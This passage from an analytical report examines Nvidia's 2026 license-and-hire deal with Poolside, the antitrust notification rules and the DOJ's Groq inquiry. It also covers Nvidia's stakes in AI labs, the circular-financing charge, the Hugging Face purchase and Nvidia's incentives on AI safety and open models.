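The label affects whether regulators can review a deal before it happens. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before one buys another's voting shares or assets above a threshold, which the government adjusts every year and which was $126.4 million in 2025. The companies must then wait, usually 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate further. Buying all of Poolside for $7 billion would clearly have required notice and a waiting period.

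The deal's separate parts fall under different rules:

- A non-exclusive license generally needs no notification, because the owner keeps the asset and can go on using and licensing it.
- Hiring people is not a purchase of shares or assets.
- Buying $1 billion of voting shares is far above the minimum. But the law exempts holdings of up to 10% if the buyer wants them solely as an investment and does not mean to influence the company.

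It is unclear whether Nvidia qualifies for that exemption. Its new shares come to 7.7%, but its older shares count too. Assuming Poolside issued no other shares in between, Nvidia would pass 10% if it already held more than about 2.5%, a stake that would have cost $75 million at the 2024 price. The agencies have also long said that a company will struggle to qualify as a passive investor in a competitor, and both Nvidia and Poolside make open-weight models. So Nvidia may well have had to file for the share purchase. Such filings are confidential, and a review of a minority stake would not stop engineers from changing jobs.

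Nvidia's $1 billion would have bought more than 10% of Poolside by itself at any pre-money valuation below $9 billion. There is no evidence that this influenced the price.

### Groq, Enfabrica and the Justice Department

Poolside was the third company with which Nvidia made this kind of deal. In September 2025, Nvidia spent more than $900 million to license Enfabrica's technology for connecting large numbers of GPUs and to hire its chief executive and other staff. The Groq deal followed in December. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying at the time, "We haven't acquired Groq." The spokesperson said Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license and hired engineers.

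Nvidia also buys companies outright. PYMNTS lists SchedMD, which makes scheduling software for large computers, and Kumo AI, for which Nvidia reportedly paid $400 million. A purchase of Kumo's size would normally require notification, so Nvidia does not always avoid filing. It may prefer a license when it wants only part of a business or when a purchase would attract opposition. Groq fits the second explanation better than Enfabrica or Poolside do. Senators Warren and Blumenthal described Groq in a letter to Nvidia as an emerging competitive threat in inference chips, which run trained models.

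Nvidia signed a license with Groq for a reported $20 billion about seven months before the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. Its report for that quarter lists patents and licensed technology that had cost $557 million in total (Nvidia, 2026), so it must have recorded most of the $20 billion as something else. This suggests that the license was a minor part of what Nvidia paid for. It does not show that Nvidia bought Groq in the legal sense, because accounting rules and antitrust law use different tests.

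The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to avoid antitrust review. The department opened the inquiry soon after the deal and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. Nvidia replied that Groq's story shows the American system working "to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". Stanciuc points out that Nvidia was defending the deal's result and said little about why it chose the structure.

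Intent matters because the notification rules require the agencies to disregard any device companies use to avoid filing and to judge the substance of the deal. But intent is hard to prove. Stanciuc notes that antitrust cases usually depend on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. Groq still exists and has raised new money. The government would have to show that the license and the hiring worked together as a merger, and Nvidia can answer that each is an ordinary business decision.

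Even a government victory might change little. Stanciuc reports that investigators could seek fines but would be unlikely to undo the deal. The fine for failing to notify was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or less than $20 million a year.

The inquiry concerns Groq, and there is no report that it extends to Poolside. A case over Poolside would probably be weaker, because Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's main product, while Poolside was a customer for Nvidia's chips and competed only with Nemotron, which Nvidia gives away. Nvidia could also argue that Poolside was about to stop competing anyway. The letter to investors supports that argument, but Poolside's statements a month earlier do not. When Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 in July, it announced that it had begun training a larger model the week before, and Kant was telling Latent Space's listeners that he was hiring for every role in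 research and engineering.

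## What Nvidia's stakes in AI labs do to incentives and concentration

The $1 billion that Nvidia agreed to invest in Poolside in 2026 is less than 1% of its holdings in other companies. Those holdings totaled $109.7 billion on October 25, 2026, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). In the nine months to that date, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock. That was nearly twelve times what it spent in the same period a year earlier, Osmonbekov reports, and almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares.

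Both figures come from Nvidia's quarterly results. The $58.1 billion is what Nvidia paid for shares during those nine months, while the $109.7 billion is the value of all its holdings on one day, regardless of when it bought them. Of the $109.7 billion, $44.2 billion was in publicly traded companies, and the other $65.5 billion was mostly in private companies, whose shares have no daily price. Companies generally record private shares at cost and revise the value when somebody buys similar shares at a new price. Part of the $65.5 billion therefore depends on recent funding rounds, including some in which Nvidia bought shares.

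### Poolside compared with other labs

Nvidia's stakes in AI labs vary widely in size and in how closely they are tied to its chips. The largest planned investment was $100 billion in OpenAI, or $10 billion for each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. It did not go ahead in that form. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a new funding round that it said included $30 billion from Nvidia.

In November 2025 Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Converge Digest noted that Anthropic would also adopt 1 gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia supplied $800 million of the $2 billion raised in October 2025 by Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-weight models, according to The Information. Nvidia also invested in Safe Superintelligence, the lab Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Reuters reported that investment in April 2025 without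 giving an amount, and said the lab was mainly using Google's chips.

| Lab | Nvidia's investment | Known condition or link to chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $100 billion planned in 2025, $30 billion announced in 2026 | The 2025 plan paid out with each gigawatt installed |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Anthropic to adopt 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
| Reflection AI | $800 million of a $2 billion round | None reported |
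| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Poolside, 2025 plan | $500 million, rising to $1 billion | Poolside meets its fundraising targets |
| Poolside, 2026 deal | $1 billion | None reported, but the deal included a license and job offers |

Poolside's 2025 terms look unusual among these deals because they made Nvidia's investment depend on other investors. Nvidia would also have supplied up to half of the money in Poolside's round, compared with 40% of Reflection's.

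The Information explains Nvidia's interest in small labs as a way to diversify its customers. OpenAI, xAI and Meta were its biggest users, but OpenAI had hedged by promising to buy chips from AMD, and both OpenAI and Meta were designing their own. A new lab that uses Nvidia's chips from the start may remain a customer. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits Nvidia's own account fairly well. Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, summarizing the company's November 2025 call with analysts, lists the aims of the OpenAI and Anthropic investments as including deeper technical relationships, wider use of CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming its chips) and good financial returns. The Safe Superintelligence stake also fits if Nvidia hoped to win over a lab that was using a competitor's chips.

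### Testing the charge of circular financing

Critics suspect that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Suppose it invests $1 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 25, so chips that sell for $1 billion cost it roughly $250 million to make. Nvidia gets its $1 billion back and keeps the shares, so in effect it has bought $1 billion of stock for the $250 million it spent making the chips.

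That is the extreme case. In general the gain depends on three things:

extra gross profit = investment × share that returns as chip sales × share of those sales that are extra × gross margin

"Extra" here means sales Nvidia would not have made without the investment. The table applies this to $1 billion at a 75% margin, ignoring taxes and overheads.

| Share returning as chip sales | Share of those sales that are extra | Extra gross profit | What the stake must be worth to break even |
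|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $750 million | $250 million |
| 50% | 100% | $375 million | $625 million |
| 50% | 20% | $75 million | $925 million |
| Any | None | Nothing | $1 billion |

The result depends much more on the second column than on the margin. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, and that would only reduce the top row to about $715 million. But if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that goes to Poolside is one another customer would have bought, so the investment has to pay for itself like any other.

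I would put the present situation near the bottom of the table.

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts in November 2026 that its suppliers were "working feverishly to build more", which suggests that supply is limiting sales more than demand is.

The first column can also exceed 100%, because Nvidia's investment may attract money from other investors, as its conditional offer to Poolside could have done in 2025.

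Nvidia responded to its critics in a November 2025 memo to analysts, arguing that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backs raise most of their money elsewhere. The first point was stronger then, when Nvidia had spent $4.95 billion on stock in nine months. It has spent $58.1 billion since January, which equals 27% of its revenue for the last two quarters and would be a smaller but still considerable share of revenue for all three. Even if the companies had spent all of that money on Nvidia's products, most of Nvidia's sales would have been funded by other sources. The charge that Nvidia finances its own sales therefore doesn't explain its growth so far, but it could describe Nvidia's behavior better if demand weakened, since an investment could then produce a sale that would not otherwise happen.

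### If the boom slows

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a slowdown would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes.

Nvidia could lose much more from a fall in revenue than from a fall in the value of its portfolio. If the whole portfolio lost half its value, Nvidia would lose about $55 billion, less than its net income for the latest quarter. A 20% fall in revenue at the same margin would cost about $17 billion of gross profit a quarter, or about $70 billion a year, and could last several years.

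Nvidia's guarantees make the warning more serious. Kress said they had reached $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports a single data center project in Ohio. That is more than the value of all the shares Nvidia owns, and lenders would be most likely to call on the guarantees during a slowdown. Nvidia also has $32 billion of future commitments to neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out its chips. Kress said Nvidia examines a customer's strength and plans closely before helping to finance a data center. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 she had promised to keep a "disciplined approach to cash flow management" while investing.

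### Whether the money helps smaller labs

Training a leading model costs so much that few companies can try, and an investor willing to back new labs could keep the industry from shrinking to three or four. Nvidia supplied 40% of Reflection's funding round. The Information also reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest in Humans&, a lab founded by a former xAI researcher. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep funding new labs, because a handful of large customers could bargain harder or replace its chips with their own.

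The leading labs, however, get much larger sums. The $30 billion for OpenAI is more than 37 times what Reflection received. Poolside's case is also discouraging, because Nvidia's backing in 2024 and its reported offer in 2025 did not get Poolside the cluster it needed, and the 2026 deal may move most of its technical staff to Nvidia. That could leave the industry with one fewer independent lab and a stronger Nemotron, which would not obviously make it less concentrated, although anyone can use Nemotron for free.

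### A supplier with stakes in its customers

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on similar arrangements between cloud companies and AI labs, covering Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, and that the investors received some rights of consultation or control. They warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it harder for a lab to switch suppliers, and give the investor sensitive technical and business information about the lab.

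The report did not examine Nvidia, and its staff could demand confidential contracts that nobody outside has seen in Nvidia's case. But most of the mechanisms have some parallel:

- **Spending.** The 2025 plan for OpenAI linked each payment to the installation of Nvidia systems.
- **Engineers.** Nvidia offered jobs to 109 people at Poolside.
- **Switching.** Code written for CUDA takes work to move to another company's chips, with or without an investment.
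- **Information.** Nvidia works with Anthropic on the design of future chips, so it presumably learns something about what Anthropic plans to run on them.

The most worrying possibility is that Nvidia will favor the labs it partly owns when chips are scarce. Nvidia expanded Anthropic's access to its newest systems through cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp's copy of Nvidia's results. That does not show favoritism, because Anthropic would be a very desirable customer even if Nvidia owned none of it. Having Nvidia as a shareholder did not save Poolside's cluster, which is evidence against favoritism. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has prioritized a lab because it held shares in it.

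Nvidia could influence a lab without openly pressuring it, because a lab that depends on one supplier for most of its chips may hesitate to annoy that supplier. Nvidia would have the power to allocate scarce chips even without a stake, but the stake adds a motive to use that power. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's broader practices for years, so better evidence may eventually appear.

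### Open models and Hugging Face

Nvidia also competes with some of the labs it invests in. It has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and calls itself the site's largest contributor. Nvidia has a reason to give models away because businesses need chips to run them. Labs that sell access to their models, including several in which Nvidia owns shares, have less reason to do so.

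On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. This purchase and the Poolside license, both connected with open models, total almost $19 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualized revenue of $150 million. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

Hugging Face's own business makes a $12.9 billion price hard to justify, but Nvidia could earn it back by selling more chips. At a 75% margin, it would need about $17 billion in extra chip sales to make that much gross profit. Free models would have to increase demand by 4% of a year's data center sales, at the current rate, for a single year.

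Competitors worry about who would control Hugging Face. More than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies use it, partly because it works with everybody's chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that this would continue and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to build on the platform or deploy through it. He resigned on November 12, and Nvidia made Kress interim chief executive while it looks for a successor, so other people will now decide how to apply his promises.

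Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep them, since developers could leave a site that had stopped being neutral. The more plausible risk is that the site gradually favors Nvidia, by showing its models first in searches or making new features work on its chips before anyone else's. This is speculation, as Nvidia does not own the site yet. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Reuters had this from two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry but not the questions (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026). In early December Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half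 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

### Safety incentives

Nvidia earns more from chips when labs train more models and more people use them. If a lab delayed a model to test it for longer, or governments limited the size of training runs, Nvidia could lose sales, and its stakes in labs could lose value. Competition between labs is also good for its sales, because each lab needs its own cluster.

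Owning shares in many labs could in principle give Nvidia a reason to favor caution. An investor in only one lab may want it to take risks to get ahead, but Nvidia gains little when one of its labs beats another, and it would suffer if an accident turned the public against the whole industry. However, Nvidia had $115.8 billion in revenue from chips in the latest quarter, compared with $1.8 billion in net gains from shares, so its incentive to sell chips probably matters more.

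Nvidia's influence is easiest to document in public debate. In July 2026 Huang, joined by other industry leaders, coauthored an open letter defending open-weight models and opposing premature restrictions on them. In his Hugging Face announcement, he argued mainly that open models let businesses, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own, and that they spread leadership in AI across more companies and institutions. He also believes they strengthen cybersecurity. Outside researchers can study an open model directly, but not one that a company keeps on its own servers.

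The case against open models is mainly about the most capable ones. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, see what they do with it, or stop them from training away its safeguards. These objections matter far more for a model that could help someone attack a power grid than for a small coding assistant. The word "premature" is the difficult part of the letter's position, because a restriction imposed after a dangerous model is released comes too late. Nvidia's commercial interest in open models doesn't make Huang's arguments wrong, but it is a reason to want to hear them from people who don't sell chips too.

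Nvidia has an interest in safety measures that sell more equipment. In the same quarter, for example, it launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes hardware that monitors AI agents independently and enforces security rules on them. Nvidia has less to gain from measures that reduce the amount of computing, such as a pause in training.

No known term of Nvidia's investments in Poolside, OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection or Safe Superintelligence concerns safety, though the full contracts are private. Nvidia appears to have missed an opportunity with Poolside. It is one of the twelve developers that METR counted as having a frontier safety policy, and it could have made its investment conditional on Poolside adopting one.

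There is also no evidence that Nvidia has used a stake to make a lab less careful or to quiet its criticism. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei publicly attacked the sale of advanced chips to China in January 2026, two months after Nvidia announced its investment in his company. Anthropic has many other investors and can also get chips from Google and Amazon. A start-up in Poolside's position, with one large backer that also makes the chips it needs, would find it much harder to disagree with that backer.
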